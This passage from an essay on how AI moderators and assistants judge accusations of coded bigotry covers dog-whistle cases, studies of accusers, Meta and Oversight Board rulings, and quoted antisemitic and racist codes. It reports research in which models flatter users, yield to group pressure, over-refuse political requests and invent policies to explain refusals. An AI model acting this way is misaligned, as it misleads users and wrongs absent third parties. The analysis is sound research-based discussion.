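The moderator can imagine that the target belonged to a different group. "Soros pays for prosecutors' campaigns" would be just as true or false if Soros were a Methodist, but "Jews pay for prosecutors' campaigns to weaken Christian countries" would no longer make sense if it named another group. Critics of anti-racist writing use a similar check when they replace "white people" with "Jews" in a passage and ask how it sounds. If it sounds bigoted, that is a good reason to check whether the passage blames people for their race, but it isn't proof, because what is false of one group may be true of another.

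This test misses speakers who use Bergmann and Erb's detour, because they deliberately leave out the group. It can also produce false alarms, because group membership is sometimes relevant, as when a newspaper reports that Catholic bishops lobbied against an abortion law.

The answer to the second question depends on how the accuser describes the resemblance. "Rich people use money to influence politics" fits nearly every complaint about campaign finance. By Bayes' rule, a feature this common is almost no evidence of bigotry, so the moderator should look for rarer ones, such as Postone's example of a villain who is behind both capitalism and communism. An ordinary lobby differs from this villain because it wants something in particular and has opponents it doesn't control.

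Pisanty supplies another, the move from describing effects to alleging a master plan. People can reasonably debate whether global business benefits from open borders because migration keeps wages down, but it is unreasonable to claim that someone designed the global labour market to destroy the Western way of life. Pisanty also describes conspiracy theorists who treat every refutation as confirmation, as the poet Ezra Pound did when he said that the *Protocols* were certainly false and that this proved them authentic.

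A language model can apply the second test by writing ten statements with the same features about groups such as drug companies, trade unions and churches. If most of them sound like ordinary politics, the resemblance to the trope is weak evidence of bigotry. However, the model's examples aren't a random sample of what people post, and the test will miss a bigot who uses an ordinary sentence. Even the rarer features may show only that the speaker believes in conspiracies, since people tell the same stories about the Illuminati and aliens.

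Evidence matters because it gives the speaker a reason other than prejudice to make the claim. But Rossi decides against making falsehood part of the definition of a trope. An honest critic of the pro-Israel lobby might get the facts wrong, and an antisemite could attack a real lobby in antisemitic terms. Real conspiracies also look unsupported until someone exposes them, as the light-bulb cartel did. The speaker's attitude to evidence may therefore be more informative than the evidence itself. Rathje borrows a distinction from the political scientist Armin Pfahl-Traughber between a conspiracy hypothesis, an assumption about a particular event, and a conspiracy ideology, which is immune to criticism.

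The comparison with other targets has a precedent in the IHRA text. AJC's *The Working Definition of Antisemitism* includes the IHRA's statement that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country isn't antisemitic. Choosing the right comparison is difficult. A Republican who attacks Soros and defends the conservative donor Charles Koch is being partisan, which is no evidence of antisemitism. It would be more revealing to ask whether the same Republican ignores non-Jewish donors who give as much to the left as Soros does.

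People also have innocent reasons to single out one target. Ullrich notes that the violence and personal consequences of the conflict in the Middle East can explain hostility to Israel and even double standards. A Palestinian whose family lost its home doesn't have to condemn every other government before criticizing Israel. And someone who thinks that all powerful people belong to one evil plot will pass this test easily, because they do say the same of everyone.

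### Soros money and AIPAC money

"Soros money is behind the protests" is a common complaint on the American right. "AIPAC money buys Congress" is a common complaint on the left about the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group. Suppose an AI moderator receives each sentence on its own, from an ordinary account on a large platform.

Both sentences resemble the trope that Jewish money controls politics, but neither mentions Jews, and both make sense with other targets. People say that Koch money was behind the Tea Party, or that the gun lobby buys Congress, and others don't generally consider those claims bigoted.

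The evidence supports a weaker version of each claim. Soros and his foundations fund many progressive organisations, as Kerstein notes, but a grant to a group that later joins a march doesn't show that Soros organised the march, or that the marchers would otherwise have stayed at home. AIPAC openly lobbies Congress and spends money to support candidates. But donors tend to choose politicians who already agree with them, so a donation followed by a friendly vote doesn't show that anyone bought the vote. The words "behind" and "buys" are both exaggerations, of a kind people usually make about their opponents' money.

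Influencing Congress is AIPAC's declared purpose, while nothing about Soros makes him the obvious organiser of a protest. But some readers may take AIPAC to stand for American Jews in general, although many American Jews oppose it. The Jerusalem Declaration's guideline on exaggerating Israel's influence could apply to the AIPAC sentence, and the long campaign against Soros makes the Soros sentence suspicious. These differences don't justify flagging one sentence and passing the other. Without further context, both are probably innocent, and an assistant could explain the trope they resemble and then say what the money is known to have paid for.

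More detail could change either verdict. The examples in the table are invented.

| Added detail | About Soros | About AIPAC | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific payment | "His foundation gave the organisers a grant last year" | "It paid for ads against our congresswoman" | Less likely to be coded, and possible to check |
| The same complaint about others | "The Kochs did this with the Tea Party" | "The gun lobby does it too" | Less likely to be coded |
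| Unlimited, secret power | "Every riot on earth leads back to him" | "Nobody in Washington votes without its permission" | More likely to be coded, though some people talk this way about every opponent |
| A plan against a people | "He wants to replace white Christians" | "They want to bleed the gentiles dry" | Very likely to be antisemitic |
| The group itself | "His tribe always does this" | "Jewish money owns this country" | Antisemitic without any need for decoding |

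In the last row, the moderator doesn't need the argument from shared structure. The speaker blames "Jewish money", so the moderator can judge the words themselves, whether or not AIPAC paid for the ads. The third row is the hardest to judge, and the account's other posts would help most there. A user who also thinks that drug companies control every doctor probably exaggerates about everything, but if all the secret rulers a user describes are Jewish, that is probably not a coincidence.

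### The "dual citizens" petition

Sasse and colleagues open their paper on finding new dog whistles with an anonymous post from Gab: "white house petition: end dual citizens from serving in us and state governments". They read it as antisemitic, explaining that "dual citizens" draws on a centuries-old suspicion that Jews are disloyal to the countries they live in, which has recently become the claim that all American Jews are also citizens of Israel.

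That claim is false, and the coded reading depends on it. A listener who believes it will take the petition as a proposal to remove Jews from government. But the petition as written would affect an official with Irish or Mexican citizenship, and it would not affect most American Jews, because they aren't Israeli citizens.

The rule has respectable precedents. Australia's constitution bars citizens of foreign powers from sitting in parliament, and several members lost their seats over it in 2017. A person can support such a rule without having Jews in mind. The question about evidence hardly applies, because the post proposes a rule and states no facts. If the poster had added that half of Congress holds Israeli passports, the moderator could check the claim, find it false, and have a much better reason for suspicion.

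Sasse and colleagues accept that dual citizenship is usually a harmless subject but say the phrase has a coded meaning in this context. The post doesn't mention Jews or Israel, so the context must be mainly Gab, which makes the coded reading more plausible. But the post also looks like a shared headline, so its wording may come from the petition and be weak evidence about the person who shared it.

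Checking how the account talks about other targets would probably settle the question. If it complains about officials with ties to many countries, the poster is probably worried about foreign loyalties in general. If it posts lists of "dual citizens" and everyone listed is Jewish, the poster almost certainly means Jews. On Gab, an AI moderator has good reason to open the petition and look for such a list before deciding, but on a forum for immigration lawyers it could reasonably let the same sentence pass.

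## Weighing the accuser's word

Suppose a Jewish user had reported the "dual citizens" petition with the comment "This means us." Such a report is direct evidence that at least one person read the post as hostile to Jews. It is often decent evidence that the phrase has a coded meaning, since the user may have seen it many times before. It is much weaker evidence of what the poster meant, because the user, like the moderator, can't know what the poster was thinking.

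An accusation raises the odds that a remark is coded only if the accuser objects to coded remarks more often than to innocent ones. If someone objects to 60 percent of coded remarks and 5 percent of innocent ones, their accusation multiplies the odds by 12. An accusation from someone who objects to 60 percent of everything the other party says, coded or innocent, does not change the odds.

An accusation is also weaker evidence when the audience is larger. Suppose, using invented figures, that each reader independently has a one in ten chance of objecting to a remark if it is coded and a one in a thousand chance if it is innocent. In a group chat of 20 people, a coded remark has an 88 percent chance of drawing at least one accusation and an innocent remark has a 2 percent chance, so an accusation there is strong evidence that the remark was coded. If 10,000 people read the remark, somebody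 will almost certainly object either way. A single angry reply under a celebrity's post is therefore almost no evidence, unless it gives a reason.

### What targets notice

In May 2016 a Twitter user addressed Jonathan Weisman, an editor at the New York Times, as "(((Weisman)))". Weisman asked what the brackets meant, and the user answered that they were a dog whistle. Neo-Nazis were putting them around Jewish names to mark people for harassment. Weisman is Jewish, but he didn't know the code until somebody used it on him. Targets often learn this way about codes that other people have never seen.

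In the 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker gives a moral reason to listen to such people. Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice makes a hearer give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. One of the book's main examples is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black defendant whose truthful account a white jury refuses to believe. Fricker wants hearers to notice the prejudice and correct for it, not to believe every accuser. The same principle protects the accused, since a moderator that discounts a denial because it comes from a rural white conservative also commits testimonial injustice.

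It is harder to establish whether targets are better at detecting racism. The best-known evidence concerns the "Marley hypothesis", named after a Bob Marley lyric about knowing your history. It holds that white Americans perceive less racism than Black Americans partly because they know less about past racism. Jessica Nelson, Glenn Adams and Phia Salter tested it in *The Marley Hypothesis* (2013) on white students at a Midwestern university and Black students at two historically Black universities. The history survey mixed real events with invented ones, so a student who believed every story of racism would have scored badly. White students were worse at telling the real events from the invented ones. They also perceived less racism, both in single incidents and in society, and the gap in knowledge statistically explained part of the difference in perception. In the University of Kansas's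 *Researcher correlates awareness of racism to knowledge of U.S. history* (2013), Adams argued that the remarkable thing is how ignorant the majority has remained, rather than how much minorities know.

The invented events address the suspicion that Black students were simply more likely to say yes, but only for the questions about history. The questions about present-day racism had no answer key, so the study can't show who was right about them.

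Even the result about history has not replicated consistently. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* describes two replications at an institution in another region. The gap in knowledge was far smaller there and not statistically significant, so it couldn't explain the gap in perception. Other psychologists reproduced the original pattern among Black and white students at a single, racially diverse university. The knowledge gap may depend on which students take the test.

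Ethan Zell and colleagues extended the idea to politics in *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022). Among 463 white Americans, Republicans knew less about historical racism than Democrats and perceived less racism today. A moderator therefore shouldn't dismiss an accuser for being a Democrat, since the accuser may know something relevant. It isn't clear whether the knowledge or the perception comes first, though, because people who already worry about racism may read more about its history. People in either party can also have this kind of knowledge. An evangelical, for example, may recognise a sneer at evangelicals that secular readers miss.

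If some accusers are reliable because of what they know, they can usually say what it is. An accuser who writes only "I'm Jewish and this is antisemitic" is asking the moderator to trust them. If they add that accounts that send them swastikas also use the phrase, the moderator has something to look up. An accuser who gives such evidence deserves more weight, but the moderator should ask the others what they have seen before dismissing their complaints.

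### Recording a complaint and upholding it

In 1993 a group of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black 18-year-old, in London. His friend Duwayne Brooks, who was with him, told the police that one attacker had shouted a racist insult, but some officers refused to accept that the murder was purely racist. Sir William Macpherson, a retired judge, led the public inquiry into the failed investigation. His 1999 report recommended that the police treat any incident as racist if it was "perceived to be racist by the victim or any other person".

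Macpherson's rule determines what the police must record and investigate. Under it, an officer can't drop a complaint just because they personally see no racism, but a court still needs proof to convict. The words "or any other person" give a passer-by's perception the same force as the victim's, which makes it implausible that the rule means a remark is racist whenever a member of the targeted group says so, though people sometimes cite it that way.

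A platform can adopt the same division by logging and reviewing every complaint but upholding only those that the evidence supports. The log also lets the platform notice when many people separately report an expression that isn't yet in any glossary.

However, even recording a complaint can do harm if the record stays attached to the speaker. Police in England recorded tweets about transgender people by Harry Miller, a former police officer, as a "non-crime hate incident" because someone had perceived them as hateful. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the national guidance on such records unlawfully interfered with freedom of expression. A platform should therefore keep unproven complaints out of the tally it uses to penalise accounts, so that ten rejected complaints don't count as a history of bigotry.

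### Motives, campaigns and disagreement

Many accusers have something to gain. A campaign worker who calls a rival candidate's slogan a dog whistle might well have done so whatever the slogan meant, so the accusation alone is weak evidence. If the same worker links to an old speech in which the candidate explains the code, the speech is as strong as evidence as it would be if a neutral historian had found it.

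A moderator weighing an accuser's motives can easily go too far and treat a bad motive as proof that the accusation is false. In 2005 Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, compared a Jewish reporter to a concentration camp guard. He later complained that people had long used the charge of antisemitism against critics of Israel's government, although the exchange had not been about Israel. David Hirsh, a British sociologist, uses the term "Livingstone Formulation" for answering a charge of antisemitism by claiming that the accuser is acting in bad faith to silence criticism of Israel. This reply moves the discussion from the remark to the accuser. Saying that someone is "playing the race card" can have the same effect.

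Hirsh is right that a charge of bad faith needs evidence, just as a charge of antisemitism does. Some accusations are tactical, and people have to be able to say so, as long as they also answer the accusation. A moderator should examine the remark before considering why anyone complained.

Some accusers work together. In 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed false complaints to get critics of the government off Facebook. A thousand reports copied from one message contain about as much information as one report. Complaints from ten people who write separately, in their own words and before the story spreads, are much better evidence, at least of how the remark sounds.

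Members of the targeted group may also disagree with each other. In a 2016 Washington Post poll, nine in ten Native Americans said the name of the Washington Redskins football team didn't bother them. In a 2020 study led by the psychologist Stephanie Fryberg, about half called it offensive. Josh Hawley's speech about a "cosmopolitan elite" also divided Jewish organisations. The accuser and the speaker can nearly always each find a member of the group who supports them. An assistant that knows of such a split should say so instead of quoting only the side its user prefers.

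### Models that side with the user

A model can also give an accuser's word too much weight because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. This matters most in private chats, where the accuser is usually the user and the accused person isn't there to object.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would side with both people in the same conflict. They started with 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had cleared every one of these posters. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the point of view of the person at fault. Eleven models judged the two versions separately, and a consistent model would have cleared one person and blamed the other.

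On average, the models cleared both people in 48 percent of cases. The rate was 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for a small Llama model. These figures are probably too high, because a rewritten story can leave out what made its narrator guilty. Alexis Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but the problem was still substantial.

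*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of these pairs. It compared the developer interface, which companies use to build a model into their own products, with the consumer apps. The table shows how often each model cleared both people.

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
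| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

So a good result through the developer interface doesn't show that it is safe to ask the app about a neighbour's remark. Klem and Peters collected the apps' answers in April and May 2026, and all four companies may have changed their apps since.

Both studies used questions about the user's own conduct, whereas an accuser asks about someone else's. A model might be less likely to condemn a stranger than to excuse its user. But the accuser, like the people in the Reddit stories, chooses which facts to include, and the models were bad at noticing what a one-sided account left out. In 76 percent of cases, they accepted the narrator's framing in both versions of the story.

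Simple remedies had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting the stories in the third person to hide which character was the user. GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35 percent of cases, down from 40 percent, and a large Llama model didn't improve. Asking GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives worked better against one-sided premises. It had accepted the poster's framing 34 percentage points more often than human commenters did when the poster was at fault, and the instruction cut that gap to 16 points.

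### How the question changes the answer

The wording of a question can matter as much as who asks it. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models became less agreeable when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" but agreed readily when "maybe?" replaced "right?".

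The newer models seem to have learned to resist one way of asking for agreement without becoming more independent in general. If this also applies to accusations, "This is a dog whistle, right?" would get a more sceptical answer than "I've concluded that this is a dog whistle. Is it?"

Choosing a cat's name has no right answer, so going along with the user could be reasonable. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) instead tested 14 open models on 42,000 factual questions. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong, accuracy fell from 57 to 28 percent. That result may exaggerate the problem, because the user is almost asking the model to repeat X. But accuracy also fell by 16 points when the wrong answer was attributed to an unnamed expert.

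Users who said they weren't very sure had the least influence in this test, the reverse of what Parikh found for "maybe?". Claiming to be an expert rather than a novice made hardly any difference. Seo and colleagues didn't test claims of group membership, such as "As a Catholic, I know what this means", so it is unclear how strongly such claims would sway a model.

A question can steer a model even if the user expresses no opinion. In *Framing QA* (2026), Kim, Bean and colleagues gave nine open models multiple-choice questions about law, finance and medicine. The models got 55 to 62 percent right when the question was neutral, 70 to 90 percent when it named the correct answer, and 48 to 62 percent when it named a wrong one. "Is this antisemitic?" also names an answer, unlike "What could this mean?"

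Pressure from several people is harder to resist than pressure from one. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had each model discuss 78 moral dilemmas with three other copies of itself. When all three argued against its first answer, the weaker models gave way in 91.5 percent of trials and the stronger ones in 41.5 percent. With one ally among the three, the stronger models mostly held firm. The copies had no new evidence about a disputed fact, since the dilemmas had no correct answer. A platform should therefore be wary of telling its model that 400 people have reported a post.

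*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of moderation, found that most of the models tested abandoned correct "harmless" verdicts more readily than correct "hateful" ones when a reviewer disagreed. An AI moderator may therefore need stronger safeguards against someone who keeps insisting that a harmless post is hateful than against someone who keeps denying that a hateful one is, though a platform would have to check this for its own model.

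### Judging the remark before the accusation

A moderator can limit these effects by controlling what the model reads and when:

1. Give the model the remark and its context, and ask what it could mean and how likely each meaning is. Leave out the accusation, the accuser's identity and the number of complaints. Save the answer.
2. Read the accusation and list the facts in it that someone could check, such as an earlier post, a missing sentence or a source for the code.
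3. Check those facts, and change the probability only for the ones that are true and that the first judgment hadn't already taken into account.
4. Start a new conversation and repeat the second and third steps with the speaker's defence in place of the accusation.
5. Give each conversation the facts that the other one confirmed, and compare the final probabilities.

In an invented case, a trade union official writes of a Catholic candidate for a school board, "We all know who he answers to, and it isn't the voters." A user calls this anti-Catholic code. Politicians often say such things about one another, so before considering the accusation, the model puts the chance that the remark is coded bigotry at 5 percent.

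The accuser says that bigots have long claimed Catholic politicians take orders from the pope, that the official called the candidate "the bishop's man" a month ago, and that everyone at the accuser's church was disgusted.

The model's estimate already accounted for the old claim, which is why it wasn't zero. The earlier post turns out to be real. If such a post is four times as likely from someone who meant the remark as code as from someone who didn't, the probability rises to about 17 percent. The disgust shows how parishioners heard the remark, and an assistant should mention it if the user asks whether the remark is hurtful. It adds little evidence about what the official meant, because the parishioners were judging from the same sentence.

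The official says the remark was about the candidate's largest donor, a company that runs private schools. The official had posted about that donation an hour earlier. If such a post is five times as likely when the remark is innocent as when it is bigoted, the probability that it is bigoted falls to about 4 percent.

In the conversation that began with the defence, the estimate falls from 5 percent to 1, then rises to 4 when the model receives the earlier post. Both conversations should end at the same figure, because under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. If one ends at 40 percent and the other at 4, something besides the facts is affecting the estimate, probably which side's account came first. The platform should then send the case to a person, and an assistant should tell the user that it can't give a reliable answer.

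The conversations have to be separate because models can stick to an earlier answer. Wang and Koch falsely told models that they had already chosen a position the models didn't favour. GPT-4o adopted that position in 91 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent when Wang and Koch attributed it to the user. Newer models were much less susceptible, but it is easy to save the first estimate outside the conversation instead of reminding the model of it.

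In a chat, the accusation usually arrives in the same message as the remark, but the assistant can still send the remark alone to a second copy of the model before it replies. It can also rewrite the accusation as a question. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic after statements than after questions, so the rewrite should help if those results apply here.

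Often the speaker hasn't offered a defence because they don't know that anyone has complained. The model can then write the best defence that the known facts allow, but it must not invent facts, such as a donor or a birth year. It should also include facts that weaken the speaker's case, since half of the Reddit stories that GPT-4o rewrote lost important details. If the penalty would be serious, the platform should ask the speaker for a defence instead.

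No one seems to have published a test of this whole procedure on accusations of bigotry. It also takes several requests per case, so a platform would probably reserve it for posts it is considering removing. Two conversations can also reach the same wrong answer, for instance if the code was not in the model's training data and neither side explains it.

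## Choosing the response and its wording

When both conversations end at the same figure, the moderator still has to decide how to respond. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the post alone | None | Act later if new evidence appears |
| Explain both readings to a user who asks | A documented coded meaning | Correct the answer, if the user is still there to read it |
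| Ask the speaker | A doubt that the answer could settle | Apologise |
| Add a note | A documented code and a modest probability of coded use | Delete the note, though some readers will remember it |
| Limit the post's reach | A probability close to what removal needs | Restore the reach, though the post may be stale by then |
| Refer the case to a person | Conflicting evidence, or a type of case that models judge badly | Nothing to undo except the delay |
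| Remove the post | A high probability, with reasons a reviewer can check | Restore the post and tell the speaker |
| Penalise the account | Several coded uses, each confirmed separately | Cancel the penalty, though lost followers and income may not return |

With the invented harms from the earlier calculation, a note made sense above 20 percent certainty and removal only above about 89 percent. An account penalty needs even more certainty, because it also affects the speaker's innocent posts. Limiting a post's reach is less mild than it looks, because a platform can do it without telling anyone, and a speaker who doesn't know about a penalty can't appeal it. Referral does the speaker little harm. Its main drawbacks are the reviewer's time and the hours a hateful post may stay up awaiting review.

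When the moderator asks the speaker what he meant, an open question works best. If it asks "What's the 88 for?", Karl can say that it is his birth year. Asking "Is that a Nazi reference?" accuses him before he has answered.

The Oversight Board has asked Meta to explain how it sets the thresholds for taking no action on a post, sending it to a human reviewer or removing it. Meta considers the request fulfilled. But the Board asked only for a description of the process, which need not include the confidence level required for each action.

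### Meta's rule on "Zionist"

Meta's hate speech rules protect people from attacks based on religion or nationality, but not politics. "Zionist" is hard to moderate under these rules because it usually means a supporter of a political movement, but some people use it to mean Jews or Israelis. Meta used to remove attacks on "Zionists" only if the post compared them to rats or if the context made clear that the word meant Jews or Israelis, as in "Today the Jews celebrate Passover. I hate those Zionists."

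In July 2024 the company widened the rule after consulting 145 outside experts and organisations. Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) lists five kinds of attack that it now removes unless they are explicitly about the political movement:

- claims that Zionists run the world or control the media
- dehumanising comparisons, for example with pigs or vermin
- calls for physical harm
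- denials of existence
- mockery for having a disease

The company conceded that there is "nothing approaching a global consensus" on what people mean by "Zionist", so it decided to judge the word together with the attack. This is a sensible rule for coded language, because someone who calls Zionists vermin is much more likely to mean Jews than someone who calls them wrong about Gaza. The moderator also doesn't have to guess what each speaker was thinking.

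A joint statement with 35 signatories, published by the Combat Antisemitism Movement (2024), welcomed the change as closing an "antisemitism loophole". 7amleh (2024), a Palestinian digital rights group, and partners including Jewish Voice for Peace objected that the change would further conflate a political ideology with Jewish and Israeli identity. This objection is weak against the ban on calls for violence, which a platform could reasonably remove whoever the target was, but stronger against the ban on claims about the media. Someone who writes that Zionists control the news may mean Jews, or may be exaggerating the influence of pro-Israel lobbyists, and the rule treats both the same.

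Meta left "Zionists are war criminals" undecided and asked the Oversight Board for guidance on such comparisons. People often use a nationality as shorthand for a government or an army, as in "the Americans bombed the bridge", and Meta generally considers such speech political. A platform that adopts this approach should extend it to other political labels. "Islamists are vermin" deserves the same scrutiny, because some people who write it mean Muslims.

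### The monkey emoji

In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Real Madrid" and "Barcelona" and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. The same month, an Instagram user in Ireland posted a video condemning teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. A commenter wanted the situation to "blow up" and hoped for "some glorious fun" in the street with all the monkeys, using the emoji instead of the word.

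Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment. Meta's automated classifier had flagged both. It then classified the Brazilian post as harmless, and did nothing about the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify the language as English. Human reviewers left both up on appeal. The Brazilian post had first gone to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Meta removed them only after the Oversight Board took up the cases, and in February 2026 the Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* overturned the original decisions.

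The Board also examined the 150 public posts with the monkey emoji that drew the most engagement over a year. Most were memes, pranks or videos of monkeys, so the emoji alone is almost no evidence of racism. In discussions about Black people, some people used it to compare Black people to animals, and others used it to condemn racism. Some users who appeared to be Black applied it to themselves or used it as a joke.

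The Irish comment is an easy case. It replied to a video about the abuse of a Black woman, the story involved no monkeys, and the writer was looking forward to more of the same. The Brazilian post is harder because the film scene contains a monkey, so the emoji could simply describe the clip, and the joke could be about clubs that treat young players as property. But the video puts Brazilian footballers, many of whom are Black, in the monkey's place, in a sport where fans have repeatedly compared Black players to monkeys. Meta's rules specifically prohibit comparing Black people to apes, so the Board had good grounds for removal even if the user only meant to mock the clubs. The Board's further claim that the post was inciting "likely and imminent" discrimination is less convincing, because it relies on the number of views and the general state of racism in football, neither of which shows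 that anyone was about to act.

The Oversight Board considered labels, warning screens and limits on distribution, and decided that none of them would protect people adequately from posts like these. For more ambiguous posts it encouraged Meta to keep exploring milder measures, including ones that let users correct their own posts. It also made three new recommendations:

1. Meta should audit the data it uses to train its automated systems, and keep adding examples of emojis in all languages, including new hateful uses.
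2. It should coordinate its existing work against hateful campaigns, so that it also protects people whom a campaign targets without naming.
3. It should watch for hateful emojis before, during and just after major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup.

Language models played no part in these cases. Meta told the Board that it was using them for second opinions, mainly on posts already flagged for removal. This can prevent innocent posts from being removed, but it would not have caught these two, which had not been flagged for removal. A platform that wants to find coded bigotry it has missed also needs a second opinion on posts that many people have reported but the first system has cleared.

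### Notice and appeal

A speaker can't defend a post without knowing what the moderator objected to. A removal notice should quote the expression, state the coded meaning the moderator found, name the rule, and disclose whether a model made the decision. Karl can then reply with his date of birth. If the notice mentions only "hateful conduct", he may not realise that the problem is his username.

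EFF, an American digital rights group, made similar demands in July 2026. It wants companies to disclose when they use automation, let users supply missing context, and have people decide appeals promptly. It cites leaked documents in which Meta's older systems for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a review of more than 200 papers by a European civil-liberties group, is more hopeful about language models, as long as platforms don't use them as "blunt removal tools". It describes sorting difficult cases, writing clearer explanations and speeding up appeals as the most promising uses. The two positions are compatible if a model collects the evidence for an appeal and a person decides it.

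Human reviewers can still be wrong. They left both monkey-emoji posts up on appeal despite having detailed guidance. A reviewer should know the code and should see the evidence before the model's verdict. In Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School uses "LLM trust deficit" to describe how people react to automated moderation. Some speakers may accept a decision from a person that they would reject from a model.

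Groups that campaign against hate worry more about what moderators miss. CyberWell, a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* to the Oversight Board. The submission includes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings. These concerns are a reason to let people who report posts appeal, as well as people who write them. In both monkey-emoji cases, the appeals came from people who had reported the posts.

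Platforms should be careful about letting a model explain its own decision. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models by asking them, among other things, for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 14 percent of these requests when the target was in one of five places with permissive speech laws, such as Japan and the United States, and 34 percent when it was in one of five places with restrictive laws, such as China and Saudi Arabia. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where no law required the refusals.

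Some models refused to write a flyer, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. The Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model behaved as it did. It wants companies to tell users clearly when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer.

The study tested what models will write, so it doesn't show that they wrongly remove criticism of China. A platform should still check, because a cautious model could mistake an attack on the Chinese government for coded hostility to Chinese people. And a model that invents a policy when it refuses to write a flyer might also invent a reason for deleting a post. The moderator should base the notice on evidence it recorded before it decided, and the platform has to keep that record. Meta doesn't keep the data for more than 30 days, so it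 could not tell the Board whether the Irish commenter had received a warning and a chance to delete the comment.

### What developers tell their assistants

An assistant in a private chat doesn't remove anything, so its developer's guidance mainly affects what it tells the user. OpenAI publishes its guidance as the Model Spec. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* lists the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024, which included assuming the best intentions from the user or developer, taking an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty, and not trying to change anyone's mind. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would put the company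 in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists responses that would make Claude annoying and less useful, including unnecessarily assuming bad intent, moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and giving a "wishy-washy" answer out of needless caution. It also sets "professional reticence" as the default for Claude's own opinions on contested political topics such as abortion.

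OpenAI's default assumption of good intentions applies to the people giving the model instructions. It doesn't cover the speaker whose remark a user has pasted in, who is usually absent. If the user is the accuser, an assistant that is charitable only to its user will tend to be uncharitable to the speaker. Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh third parties' interests, and don't want it to help anyone defame real people. An assistant should give the speaker the same benefit of the doubt as the user until the evidence points the other way.

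An assistant can discuss dog whistles without giving its political opinions. For example, it can use the evidence to estimate what Josh Hawley probably meant by "cosmopolitan". Whether globalisation has been good for Missouri is a political question, so there it can set out the arguments without taking a side. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to be accurate about any topic.

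### The remark and the person

The moderator's finding should be about the post, not the person who wrote it. A reader can check "this post uses a neo-Nazi code" by looking at the post, but checking "Karl is a neo-Nazi" would mean reviewing years of his words and actions. Karl can also delete or explain a post, but he can hardly disprove a claim about his character. A moderator doesn't usually need to make such a claim to apply a platform's rules on hateful posts.

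Experiments on confronting people about prejudice offer some support for a calm approach. In a 2006 paper, the psychologists Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark led participants to make stereotyped inferences about Black people and then had someone object. The participants disliked being corrected, and resented the critic more when the objection was hostile. They also felt bad about themselves and gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards, but hostile objections were no more effective than milder ones.

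Field experiments on Twitter found smaller or less consistent effects. Kevin Munger (2017) used bots to rebuke white men who had harassed others with a racist slur. The men significantly reduced their use of the slur only when the bot appeared to be a white man with many followers. Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2021) replied to 1,350 users who had posted xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy led to slightly fewer such messages over the next four weeks, while humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. In a 2022 study by Katsaros and colleagues, Twitter asked people to reconsider replies that looked offensive before posting them. Users who saw these prompts posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than users who didn't. The improvement was small, but the prompts didn't remove any posts, so they are a good example of the milder measures the Oversight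 Board wants for ambiguous cases.

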